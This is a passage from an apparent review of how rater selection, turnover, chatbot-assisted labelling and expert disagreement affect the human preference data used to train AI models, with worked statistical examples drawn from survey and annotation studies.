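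Less directly relevant comparisons point in the same direction. In a Canadian study of prescribing for high blood pressure, *A theory-based process evaluation alongside a randomised controlled trial*, 9.2% of respondents had a university affiliation, compared with 2.1% of nonrespondents. *Case management training needs to support vocational rehabilitation for case managers* summarises several studies of general practitioners in which nonrespondents tended to be older, less qualified and less interested in the topic. It also cites a survey of physicians in which respondents differed from nonrespondents on every demographic variable, despite an 86.7% response rate.

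A Danish survey, *Delayed antibiotic prescription for upper respiratory tract infections in children*, found no such difference. It had a 49% response rate, and its respondents resembled nonrespondents in sex, location, trainee status and the level of antibiotic use in their municipality. But the survey was about physicians' views of delayed prescriptions, which could differ between the two groups even if these characteristics did not.

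So refusers differ from respondents in many of these surveys, most plausibly in their experience of the subject and interest in it. Evidence about age, sex and location is mixed. The most important question for preference data is whether refusers hold different opinions, and there is very little evidence on it because researchers rarely learn what refusers think.

Dropout is easier to study than refusal because people who drop out have already answered at least once. In the Canadian study, 632 physicians returned the first questionnaire and 468 returned the second. On the first questionnaire, the 164 who dropped out had given similar answers about their attitudes and intentions to those who stayed. This is reassuring about one round of dropout, although it can't show whether the dropouts' views changed afterwards.

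Brtnikova, Crane and colleagues (2018) describe the closest survey equivalent of a standing panel of physicians in *A method for achieving high response rates in national surveys*. Between 2008 and 2013 they set up eight networks of about 400 American primary-care physicians each and surveyed each network about vaccines up to six times in two years, without paying the members. They invited random samples of professional society members, then filled quotas by region and type of practice. Response rates for the 13 surveys ranged from 66% to 83%, but fell by an average of 17 percentage points between a network's first survey and its last. About 13% of members never answered a survey after joining, and these members were more often men (60%, compared with 51% of the others).

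An earlier study by the same team compared such networks with random samples from the American Medical Association's list of physicians. The two groups were generally similar, including in their answers to key questions. This suggests that recruiting physicians to an expert panel for repeated work need not distort their views much. However, physicians in the random samples could also refuse, and if the same uninterested physicians stayed out of both groups, the comparison would not reveal the resulting bias.

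### Forecasters who come and go

The Survey of Professional Forecasters is closer in size to many AI panels. Every quarter the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks a group of economists to predict American growth and inflation. Clements counts an average of 39 respondents per survey between 1991 and 2014, with one or two joining and one or two leaving each time. Others skip a quarter and come back.

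Even this modest turnover can distort changes in the average forecast. Suppose three economists expect inflation of 2%, 3% and 7%, an average of 4%. The next quarter, the first two raise their forecasts to 2.3% and 3.6%, and the third doesn't reply. The average drops to about 3%, although everyone who answered expects more inflation than before.

Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2011), in *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts by a panel*, therefore warn against reading trends from the panel's average. They recommend following individual forecasters or, if a single number is needed, calculating it for a group with fixed membership. In the example, the average for the two economists who answered both times rose from 2.5% to 2.95%.

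They also suggest a way to include missing forecasters. As Clements describes it, the analyst assumes that a missing forecaster's view changed by an amount between the smallest and largest changes among those who answered twice. The third economist's forecast would then have risen by 0.3 to 0.6 points, and the average for all three by 0.4 to 0.5. Clements objects that this range is too narrow if missing forecasters differ systematically from the others.

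Turnover would be harmless if new members came at random from a stable population and people's decisions to answer were unrelated to their beliefs. Engelberg and colleagues knew of no evidence for either assumption. Clements later found that economists who were about to leave made less accurate growth forecasts than those who stayed. Their probability forecasts for inflation also looked worse, but not clearly so after he allowed for lasting differences between individuals.

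Johnson, Luciani and colleagues (2026) find that forecasters joining and leaving can also produce artificial jumps in the combined forecasts of a similar survey run by the European Central Bank. Clements mentions research suggesting that fewer forecasters reply to that survey when the economic outlook is more uncertain, perhaps because a forecast then takes more work. Physicians who can skip tasks may likewise skip the ones they are unsure about. The labels on the closest calls would then come disproportionately from the physicians who feel most certain, and the reward model would learn from an apparent consensus.

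### People who take surveys for a living

*Professional respondents in non-probability online panels* (Hillygus, Jackson and Young, 2014) distinguishes people who join panels looking for paid surveys from people who become experienced because one panel keeps asking them questions. The first is a selection effect and the second is panel conditioning, but researchers tend to measure both by counting the surveys a person has taken.

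In *Research on “Professional Respondents” in Nonprobability Panels*, Hansen, Bilgen and Dutwin (2023) asked people how many surveys they had completed in the past 30 days. The median was 10 among opt-in panelists and 3 among members of NORC's probability-based panel. Hillygus and colleagues cite a 2006 study by the research firm comScore in which fewer than 1% of the members of ten large American panels supplied 34% of the completed questionnaires.

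The evidence that professional survey takers rush and lie is weak, although Gallup warns of this and the view is common. In *Professional Respondents in Opt-in Online Panels*, Zhang and colleagues (2020) divided people in four surveys of about 2,400 respondents each into professionals, average members and novices, based on how many surveys they had completed and how many panels they belonged to. Professionals were the most likely to say they had joined for the money, but novices gave the most low-quality answers. One explanation is that people who depend on the income have more reason to do the job properly.

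Matthijsse, de Leeuw and Hox (2015), in *Internet Panels, Professional Respondents, and Data Quality*, reached a similar conclusion using data from 19 Dutch panels, which together covered 90% of the country's online market-research respondents. They used latent class analysis, a statistical method for inferring types of people from patterns in their answers, instead of setting a cut-off. They identified four types, ranging from professional to altruistic, and found that the professionals were no great threat to data quality. In both studies, professionals finished faster but were no more likely to give the same answer all the way down a grid of questions.

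These studies relied on people to report how many surveys they took, and someone who suspects that researchers dislike professional survey takers may report fewer. A team of political scientists avoided this problem by asking survey participants for their browsing histories. They recruited one American sample through Facebook advertisements, another from the polling firm YouGov, and a third from Lucid, a marketplace that gathers respondents from many companies. The records covered up to 60 or 90 days in 2018 and 2019 and contained more than 96 million web visits.

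The researchers classed people as professional survey takers if they made more than 100 visits to survey sites on an average day online, or if such sites took up more than half of their visits or more than half of their browsing time. A visit could mean signing up, choosing a survey or collecting a reward, so 100 visits meant far fewer than 100 surveys.

| Measure | Facebook advertisements | YouGov | Lucid |
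|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 707 | 957 | 2,222 |
| Share of web visits going to survey sites | 10.2% | 23.9% | 54.6% |
| Professionals, lowest estimate | 1.7% | 7.6% | 34.7% |
| Professionals, meeting any of the three criteria | 11.9% | 16.6% | 71.4% |
| How much faster the median professional finished | 13.4% | 18.7% | 6.9% |
| Tried at least one questionnaire more than once | 26.7% | 15.3% | 71.5% |

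The number of professional survey takers depended far more on where the researchers recruited than on any characteristic of Americans in general. People in the Lucid sample visited survey sites more than all other websites combined.

There was less evidence that professionals answered carelessly. They gave identical answers down a grid somewhat more often than other respondents in all three samples, but the difference was statistically significant only for YouGov and disappeared under other definitions of a professional. When the researchers repeated questions in a later survey, professionals' answers were just as stable as other people's. Professionals also did not differ consistently from other respondents in demographics or politics across the samples.

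Repeated attempts at the same questionnaire were more worrying. The team counted one whenever somebody returned to a questionnaire at least an hour later, having visited other pages in between. In the Facebook, YouGov and Lucid samples, 74%, 69% and 85% of professionals had done this, compared with 21%, 8% and 45% of non-professionals. The browsing records show only attempts, many of which the survey software may have blocked. But some people were evidently trying to get paid twice, and raising the minimum gap to a day reduced the totals only slightly.

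Selection affects this study as well. Only about 30% of the Facebook participants and 16% of the Lucid participants shared their histories, in return for a chance at a gift card or for payment. People who take surveys for money may be more willing to sell their data, and adjusting for that reduces the lowest Lucid estimate from 35% to about 20%.

A person with two accounts does more damage to preference data than to a poll of thousands. If the preferred answer in each pair is decided by majority vote from three physician accounts, and one person holds two of them, she decides every verdict. Her two sets of votes will also match almost perfectly, which a manager could mistake for quality.

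### When respondents ask a chatbot

The browsing records predate ChatGPT. Paid respondents can now give a question to a language model and paste in the reply. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid crowdworkers to summarise medical research abstracts, then used keystroke records and a text classifier to detect machine-written summaries. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Simone Zhang, Xu and Alvero asked participants on an online research platform, and 34% said they had used a language model to help with open-ended questions.

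Neither group consisted of experts, and both figures are for writing tasks. Choosing between answer A and answer B takes no writing, so there is less to gain from a chatbot's help. But most of the work of comparing two long medical answers is reading them carefully, and a chatbot can do that in seconds. Experts who write rubrics or ideal answers do the same kind of task as the people in these studies.

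A chatbot's opinion can enter preference data this way and come back as training. Suppose physicians who judge for themselves split evenly on the clonidine pair, but a fifth of the labels come from people who ask the model under development. Suppose also that this model currently gives "go today" answers 60% of the time and picks them as the better answer equally often. The share of labels favouring A is then

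$$0.8 \times 50\% + 0.2 \times 60\% = 52\%$$

With the earlier training settings ($\beta = 0.5$), one round of tuning on those labels moves the model from 60% to 64%. Two more rounds, each with new labels collected in the same way, move it to 69% and then 75%. With honest labels it would have stayed at 60%, because the physicians have no preference. The loop depends on the developer starting each round from the previous model. If raters use a competitor's chatbot instead, their labels bring in that company's preferences.

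Checks for careless work would catch little of this chatbot use. Zhang, Xu and Alvero found that machine-written answers resemble one another more than human ones do, so chatbot use should raise agreement between raters. Stable answers to repeated questions, which counted in the professionals' favour in the browsing study, are also weaker evidence of attention when a model can supply them.

### Pay, licences and reputation

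Impostors are a smaller problem on expert panels than on consumer panels because firms can check licences. *Factors Associated With Clinician Recommendations for Colorectal Cancer Screening Among Average-Risk Patients* used a commercial panel of more than 200,000 clinicians, whose operator checks specialty, medical school and graduation year against professional databases. Surveys on that panel have an average response rate of 10.5%. A licence check can confirm that a respondent is a physician, but it does not show how respondents differ from the roughly 90% of invited clinicians who do not respond.

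Experts also earn more. Pew pays its panelists $5 to $20 a survey. *Using Telehealth to Deliver Primary Care to Adolescents* describes a verified clinician panel that paid up to $80, and 61% of its physicians responded. Higher pay may well bring in busier people, but these panels differ in too many other ways to show that pay caused the higher response rate. Hourly pay, which is common in AI work, also removes the incentive to rush that a fixed fee per survey creates.

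A physician has more to lose from being caught cheating than a professional survey taker does, since the firm knows her name and can drop her from well-paid work. That should discourage duplicate accounts and random clicking, but it also gives her a reason to choose whatever the reviewer seems to want, which the studies of professional survey takers were not designed to detect. Speed, the usual warning sign in those studies, is also less useful here, because an experienced physician may spot a missing emergency warning in ten seconds.

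The results on interest in the subject probably apply best to expert panels. Physicians who answered surveys tended to know and care more about the topic than those who didn't. For a panel that judges chatbots, the topic includes AI, so its volunteers may like AI more than their colleagues do.

Removing moonlighters, who take part for the money, could make a panel less representative. In a 2010 political survey of 1,000 YouGov panelists, Hillygus and colleagues found that frequent survey takers were less interested in politics and knew less about it than the others. Opt-in political samples contain too many politically engaged people, so excluding the frequent survey takers would have increased the bias. Suppose 40% of all physicians are comfortable with a chatbot advising patients to wait. If half of a panel are moonlighters, who are comfortable with it at the same rate, and half are AI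 enthusiasts, 70% of whom are comfortable with it, then 55% of the panel is comfortable with it. A developer who dismissed the moonlighters to improve quality would raise that share to 70%.

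## Comparisons of experts with one another and with ordinary users

As the selection formula implies, who joins or leaves a panel matters only if the eligible people would judge differently from one another. These differences are easier to study than refusal because researchers only need several people to judge the same answers. They have done this with physicians, psychiatrists, programmers and business experts, and have compared some trained raters with lay people. The results depend heavily on what the raters judged, and the statistics are easy to misread.

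### Reading the agreement figures

The simplest measure is the share of items on which two raters give the same label, but some of that agreement would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of items on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each rater kept her own mix of labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement equal to chance.

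Kappa, a measure of chance-corrected agreement, can be low because nearly all the answers deserved the same label, even when experts rarely disagree. Suppose two physicians mark answers as safe or unsafe and agree on 90% of them. If each calls half the answers safe, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is 0.80. If each calls 90% of the answers safe, chance alone would produce 82% agreement, and kappa is only 0.44. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) reports this effect for answers from two weak models. Physicians judged most of those answers incorrect, so their raw agreement was high and their chance-corrected agreement was lower.

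Researchers often use weighted kappa to measure agreement on scales with more than two points. The usual version weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 4 and 5.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is more confusing because the name is used for two different quantities. In the effective-sample-size formula, it was the share of variation that comes from the raters, so a high value was bad. Agreement studies usually use it for the share that comes from real differences between the answers, which should be high.

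### Physicians grading against written criteria

The largest of these datasets comes from HealthBench, for which physicians recruited by OpenAI judged whether model answers met written criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgments from 186 physicians. Each case paired one answer with one criterion, and nearly all had two graders. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

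Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variation in the labels into three parts. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4%, the criterion for 15.8%, and everything else for 81.8%. The last figure includes real differences between answers as well as disagreement between physicians. If one answer clearly includes advice to call an ambulance and another clearly doesn't, two physicians can agree on how to label each answer, and the labels will still differ between the answers.

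Based on the published figures, roughly 60% of the variation in labels comes from physicians who disagree about the same case, and roughly 40% from differences between cases. With yes-or-no labels, the variance among physicians who judge the same case is half the chance that two of them disagree, or about 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. This corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.38.

Physicians disagree quite a lot, but hardly any of the disagreement arises because some are more lenient overall than others. A physician's overall rate of "met" judgments typically differs from the average by 6 or 7 percentage points. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 points.

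This is encouraging for developers, because with a rater share of 0.024 instead of the 0.1 assumed earlier, 20,000 labels from 40 experts would be as informative as about 1,540 independent judgments instead of 393. But the 0.024 figure may not apply to preference data, since a written criterion leaves less room for a physician's own taste than the question of which answer is better. OpenAI's recruitment may also have narrowed the range of views among the 186 physicians. An average over 34 criteria can also hide stronger leanings on a few of them, since a physician who is strict about emergencies and lenient about tone would look average overall. Physicians split on 25.8% of cases about emergency referrals, the subject closest to the clonidine question, compared with 19.2% for whether an answer hedged appropriately.

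Borgohain and Mariathas's 2.4% can't meaningfully be compared with the ICC of 0.43 among clinicians in another study, though they call the latter substantially higher. The 0.43 measures how well clinicians agreed, while the 2.4% measures how much raters varied in their general leniency.

### Three psychiatrists

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found much larger differences in general strictness. Three psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then scored 360 model answers on eight 5-point scales. The answers were to invented messages about suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and other conditions. The ICC, here a measure of agreement, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 for a single psychiatrist's scores and from 0.22 to 0.56 for the average of all three.

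Agreement was lowest on boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer stated the chatbot's limits. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that psychiatrist A gave a 4. Interviews explained the gap. C wanted the answer to remind users explicitly that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

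Averaging scores from more psychiatrists would make them more reliable. Clinical researchers conventionally call an ICC of 0.75 excellent. If these three psychiatrists are typical, the standard formula implies that a developer would need nine to reach that level across all the scales, and 32 to reach it on boundaries. However, Jafari and colleagues chose the three for their different specialties and outlooks, so they may disagree more than psychiatrists usually do.

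The low figures are also less worrying for preference data than for scores. The ICC that Jafari and colleagues used counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement, but that difference cancels out when a rater compares two answers. If C marks both clonidine answers two points lower than A does, the two raters still prefer the same answer. A difference in strictness matters more when a developer converts scores to pass or fail.

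Jafari and colleagues argue that each psychiatrist applied a coherent clinical philosophy. The interviews support this for boundaries, but their description of psychiatrist C as consistently the most critical is doubtful. They base it on C giving the lowest marks for quality and the highest for severity of harm, yet the rubric in their appendix defines a severity score of 5 as no foreseeable harm. If C followed that rubric, C's average of 4.73 means that C considered the answers almost harmless.

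### Where several answers are acceptable

For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) hired 73 programmers through Prolific to compare 2,944 pairs of Python snippets. The snippets in each pair differed in how efficient, readable or heavily commented they were, or in how far they were split into separate functions. Three programmers rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second).

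On the six-point scale, two programmers' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, and by 1.93 for comments. Ratings chosen uniformly at random would have differed by 1.94 points on average.

Firm but opposing preferences could produce these figures, and so could careless clicking. For example, in a group split evenly between people who always answer 0 and people who always answer 5, the average gap would be 2.5. To qualify, each programmer had to identify which snippet in each of eight pairs ranked higher on a property such as number of comments or complexity, but this tests knowledge, not whether somebody has a settled preference. Mokhova and colleagues deliberately report no agreement coefficient because they do not think these questions have a correct answer.

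Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tested how well a small open model could predict individual experts' exact scores for business proposals. The nine experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry, had scored the proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. Without any training, the model matched one expert's scores 2.3% of the time and another's 33.8%. After training on each expert's own scores, it matched them between 21.5% and 45.9% of the time, depending on the expert.

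These percentages measure how much each expert differed from one particular model, not how much the experts differed from one another. An expert who gives most proposals a 3 will look easy to imitate if the model also favours 3s. The result still matters to developers because the same method, with a similar amount of data, reproduced some experts' judgments far better than others'.

Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to write down their criteria. Adding an expert's stated criteria to a model already adapted using her professional background reduced the number of exact matches for seven of the nine experts. The experts wrote their criteria after scoring, so some may have been rationalising. Still, developers who ask experts to write rubrics may get rules that the experts don't follow themselves.

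### Replacing one member of a panel of three

A majority vote turns all these differences into a single label. Suppose three physicians judge the clonidine pair, and the developer replaces one of them with another physician drawn at random from the profession. The label changes only if the two who remain disagree and the newcomer votes differently from the person she replaced. If a share $p$ of the profession prefers answer A, two random physicians disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. Both conditions must hold, so the chance that the label changes is

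$$\left[2p(1-p)\right]^2$$

For an evenly divided profession, this is $0.5 \times 0.5$, or 25%.

| Share of the profession that prefers A | One member replaced | Two replaced | All three replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 38% | 50% |
| 75% | 14% | 21% | 26% |
| 90% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| 98% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Each cell shows the chance that the majority label changes. This chance is negligible when nearly all physicians agree, as they do about the danger of stopping clonidine suddenly.

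ClinAlign's three physicians split two to one on 45% of their pairs. If one were removed at random, the other two would disagree on two thirds of those pairs, or 30% of the total. If the three were drawn at random from their profession, replacing one with another random draw would change between 9% and 15% of the 7,034 labels, or roughly 630 to 1,060. The lower figure applies if every pair was equally contentious, and the higher one if each pair either divided the profession evenly or not at all.

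The reward model might barely change if these reversals went in both directions. A newcomer who consistently prefers one kind of answer is a bigger problem. Suppose the two remaining members split on half the pairs, and the newcomer is 10 percentage points more likely than her predecessor to choose the cautious answer. Her vote decides the label only when the others split, so the share of cautious labels rises by 5 points. If that share rises from 50% to 55%, a model tuned with the earlier settings ($\beta = 0.5$ and equal starting odds) gives the cautious answer 60% of the time.

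One member can also dominate a panel without anyone intending it. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians and the study's author labelled the same 50 items. The clinicians' kappa with each other was only 0.47, but the author agreed with one of them on 47 of the 50 items, so the majority label almost always matched the author's. The study treats that label as secondary and uses the two clinicians' separate judgments as its main reference, which seems right.

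Most developers keep only the majority's verdict, so a model can be marked wrong for agreeing with a competent expert in the minority. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of AI systems that grade medical answers, describes a system that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority 51% of the time.

### Trained raters and lay raters

How experts and lay people differ depends on whether they are describing an answer or saying how much they like it. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) collected model responses to people who were venting or asking for advice on Reddit. They distinguished between soothing the user, reframing the situation, and endorsing the user's account of it, for example by agreeing that a sister had acted out of spite. Two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme coded 60 responses. Ninety-four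 American adults from Prolific coded those 60 and 30 more, with about three people coding each response.

The trained raters' weighted kappa was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing. The lay raters' ICC was 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08, respectively. Chi and colleagues report these in the same columns of a table, but the comparison is rough, even though the two statistics are closely related mathematically. The researchers chose the 60 responses to cover a wide range of endorsement, which tends to raise agreement. The same two trained raters also coded all 60, while each lay rater saw only three responses.

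In a more direct test, a majority of the lay raters noticed 18 (60%) of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters had marked. With so few instances, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The lay raters correctly saw no endorsement in 86% of the instances where both trained raters had found none.

The lay raters compared better with the trained raters when scores were averaged. Their average endorsement score had a kappa of 0.41 with the trained raters' average, about the same as the two trained raters had with each other. Averaging reduces the effect of individual quirks, so this doesn't show that one lay person is as reliable as one counsellor, but a few lay people together did pick up some of what the counsellors saw.

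The lay raters also scored how helpful each response was. When the model wrote as a friend, it endorsed more and reframed less than when it wrote as a therapist, but its average helpfulness scores were almost equal (2.87 out of 4 as a friend and 2.78 as a therapist). Training on such scores would do little to steer a model away from endorsing a user's grievances. It is unknown whether training on the preferences of trained raters would do more, because Chi and colleagues had them code behaviour, not choose the better response.

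Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, used 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Three communication experts, all of them co-authors of the study, answered 21 different questions about empathy across four sets of conversations. Their median weighted kappa with one another was 0.58. The median between the experts and crowdworkers was 0.33. (The discussion in the paper gives 0.20, but its results for the individual questions support 0.33.)

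The crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, a supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts considered this dismissive. Of four crowdworkers, one agreed, one thought it validated the other person's emotions, one thought it encouraged her to say more, and one thought it showed understanding.

The crowd was too generous by the experts' standard. For one set of conversations, the researchers also knew how the people seeking support had felt about the replies. On six of the nine questions for that set, the crowd's ratings were closer to the support-seekers' than the experts' were, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues caution that crowdworkers and support-seekers may both give high ratings to be polite, so their ratings could agree without any shared insight. Even so, the experts'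 agreement with the support-seekers was very low. These results give a developer little reason to ask an expert whether the daughter in the clonidine case would feel reassured.

Other comparisons are mixed. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), which covers problems such as a partner's tracking app, lay participants did not give significantly better ratings to the answers that experts had judged perfect. There were only 22 such answers, so the study could have missed a modest difference. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), however, licensed therapists and general users both rated a model's answers above answers written by therapists.

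### Mistakes or different standards

Developers often treat disagreement among experts as error and try to reduce it with clearer instructions and more training. HealthBench provides some evidence for this view. Physicians had tagged some questions as ambiguously worded or missing information, and others as medically uncertain even with all the details. Graders disagreed on 28% of cases where information was missing or unclear, but on only 13% where the medicine was uncertain, the same rate as where there was no uncertainty. If disagreement mainly reflected divisions within medicine, the medically uncertain questions should have produced more of it. Kumar and colleagues' experts likewise agreed most about things they could point to in the text, such as whether the supporter had given practical advice.

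When a daughter asks about her father's health without mentioning his blood pressure, whether he has fallen, or how far away the clinic is, a physician rating the answers has to fill in the missing details, probably from experience. A psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study said of rating such messages, "I might imagine a different person than you do." An emergency physician may picture a sicker father than a family doctor does, without either being wrong. The choice of panel then determines which kind of patient the model learns to advise. Physicians would agree more if the missing details were added, but real users will continue to leave them out.

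Older medical research shows that such differences can vary with physicians' specialty and employer, which random mistakes would not do. Ayanian, Landrum and Normand (1998) asked 1,058 American internists, family practitioners and cardiologists when coronary angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, was appropriate after a heart attack. In uncomplicated cases, cardiologists who performed invasive procedures favoured it more than other cardiologists and primary-care physicians did. Physicians at hospitals that offered bypass surgery also favoured it more than those elsewhere, while physicians employed by health maintenance organizations, insurers that also provide care, favoured it less.

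Ayanian and colleagues also compared the surveyed physicians' ratings with those of a panel of nine experts. On a nine-point scale, the panel's median rating was within one point of the physicians' median for 17 of 20 kinds of patient. But the panel gave lower ratings when patients were older, and the surveyed physicians did not.

*Concordance of physician ratings with the appropriate use criteria for coronary revascularization* (Chan, Brindis and colleagues, 2011) found something similar for procedures that restore blood flow to the heart. As a group, 85 practising cardiologists put 57 of 68 situations in the same category as an official panel, but individual cardiologists' agreement with the panel, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.05 to 0.76. A panel can therefore reflect its profession's middle opinion well even though many individual members would make poor substitutes for the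 panel.

None of the studies of AI raters compares a panel with a random sample of its profession. The two heart studies come closest, but Chan and colleagues' cardiologists came from ten institutions, and Ayanian and colleagues surveyed three types of physician in five states. Both panels also judged medical procedures rather than chatbot answers.

This makes it risky to train away disagreement before finding out what caused it. If physicians overlook a warning in a long answer, training them to find it improves the labels. But instructions that reserved high marks for answers that say "I am an AI" would also have removed the psychiatrists' dispute about boundaries from the scores. A and C would then have given similar scores, and the ICC would have risen, without either having to change their mind about what a distressed user needs, because whoever wrote the instructions would have decided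 that for them.

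## Studies in which the same raters label again

Several research teams have given raters the same items twice. Differences between raters can't explain why one person's two labels disagree. If a physician marks an answer differently in May than she did in March, the rating work may have changed her, something else may have, or she may never have been sure. Repeat labeling helps to separate these possibilities.

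### How often answers change anyway

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people compare pairs of model answers and choose the one they would prefer to receive. Ten of them returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Choices that people had first marked as "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones.

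Three days is hardly long enough for much panel conditioning, and ordinary uncertainty can explain the figure. A rater who chooses A 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, makes the same choice twice on 68% of pairs, which is also how often two such raters would agree with each other. This calculation ignores the "about the same" option, which the participants also had. Nearly a third of a rater's labels can therefore change without any change in her preferences.

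To find conditioning, a developer has to look at the direction of the changes:

$$\text{net shift towards A} = \frac{\text{switches to A} - \text{switches to B}}{\text{number of repeated pairs}}$$

A physician who judges 400 pairs twice and changes 128 of her choices has a within-rater agreement of 68%, whichever answers the changes favour. Her share of cautious choices stays the same if 64 changes favour the more cautious answer and 64 favour the other, but it rises by 10 points if the split is 84 to 44.

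Raters may be more consistent when they describe responses than when they state preferences. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two model responses were in form, in meaning and overall. When they later rated some pairs again with the responses in reverse order, their ratings moved by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale, which could mean that about a quarter of the ratings moved by one point. The two studies measure consistency differently, so the comparison is loose, but the result fits the food industry's practice of asking trained assessors to describe a product rather than say whether they like it.

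### Twenty-five annotators, before and after

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) examines in unusual detail whether labelling changes the people who do it. Its 25 annotators looked for social influence in 1,021 AI-written dialogues in which someone tries to sway a teenager. They formed two groups of experts (psychologists and communication specialists) and three other groups (adolescents, parents and teachers), with five people in each. One person from each group labelled each dialogue, marking which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, appeared. The annotators also listed the influencer's possible intentions, the target's reactions and the likely consequences, and rated how certain they were.

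Each annotator labelled 30 texts in the first week, about 175 others over the next two weeks, and the original 30 again in the last week. This produced two sets of labels for 150 texts.

On average across techniques, annotators kept 65% of their original labels. Choosing the same number of techniques at random the second time would have kept about 12%, or somewhat more because some techniques are common. The total number of labels barely changed (from 1,821 to 1,816), so annotators must have added about as many as they dropped. They kept 75% of their labels for "door-in-the-face", in which someone makes an outrageous request so that the next one seems modest, but only 41% for the vaguer "liking". The most common substitution was from "liking" to a technique called "labeling".

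| Measure | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per text | 6.56 | 5.86 |
| Certainty, on a five-point scale | 3.67 | 3.92 |
| Agreement among experts | 0.383 | 0.405 |
| Agreement among non-experts | 0.290 | 0.286 |
| Consequences listed per text, experts | 2.28 | 3.27 |
| Consequences listed per text, non-experts | 2.45 | 2.51 |
| Workload score | 50.8 | 60.6 |

Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa. Among all 25 annotators, it rose from 0.319 to 0.327, which was not a statistically significant change. Only two experts labelled each text, so the experts' figure measures how well a psychologist agreed with a communication specialist. Even after a month of work, experts agreed with their own earlier labels (0.514) more than with one another, and so did non-experts (0.394).

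The researchers then gave language models either the first or the second set of labels to learn from and tested them on the roughly 800 other texts whose labels a majority of annotators had agreed on. They scored each model by dividing the number of techniques that both it and the annotators marked by the number that either marked. With 30 examples in its prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.521 using the first labels and 0.536 using the second. With three examples, there was almost no difference. A small Llama model fine-tuned on the full set scored 0.268 using the first labels and 0.275 using the second. When the researchers accepted any technique marked by at least two of the five annotators, instead of at least three, the differences were no longer significant.

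Markiewicz and colleagues conclude that competence may have risen, particularly among people who were already experts. They cite *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2017), a study of long-term crowdworkers by Hata and colleagues, to support the idea that crowdwork can teach the people who do it. But they also cite a 2023 study by Abercrombie and colleagues on hate-speech labelling, in which people agreed less with their own earlier labels over time.

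### Better judgment or a house standard

Markiewicz and colleagues define a rise in competence as better work, or equally good work in less time. They have no correct answers to compare the labels with, so they infer quality from agreement, detail and the models' scores. Each could have improved for reasons other than competence.

The study had no comparison group that labelled the 30 texts, waited two weeks and labelled them again. Someone who reads a dialogue for the second time may work faster and notice more consequences without being any better at reading a new one. Rereading can't explain all of the change, because annotators also got steadily faster on the unfamiliar texts in between, but it could explain much of the experts' additional detail. With a comparison group, the researchers could have subtracted its change from that of the annotators who kept working. For example, if cautious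 choices rose by 8 points among physicians who had labelled for a month and by 5 points among physicians who had waited, only 3 points would be due to the work.

After the annotators labelled the first 30 texts, the organisers held a calibration session to answer questions and clear up technical misunderstandings. They avoided using any of the texts as examples. But the annotators had all heard the same answers before giving any later labels, so the session may have caused some of the changes.

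The session also weakens the test of the models, because the same 25 people labeled the test data after the session. Suppose a dialogue contains flattery and a remark that could count as either liking or labeling. The annotators call the remark liking before the session and labeling afterwards. A model trained on the early labels predicts "flattery, liking", but the test labels are "flattery, labeling". The two sets have three techniques between them and share only one, so the model scores 0.33. A model trained on the later labels scores 1, even if liking was the better description. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out the same problem with reward models, which developers may test on held-out judgments from the same raters.

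Greater agreement among the experts is just as ambiguous. Suppose two experts each judge whether a technique is present with 80% accuracy and make independent mistakes. They agree on 68% of cases. If practice raises their accuracy to 85%, they agree on 74.5%. But if their accuracy stays at 80% and they adopt a common rule for a fifth of the cases, they agree on 74.4% ($0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.68$), whether or not the rule is good.

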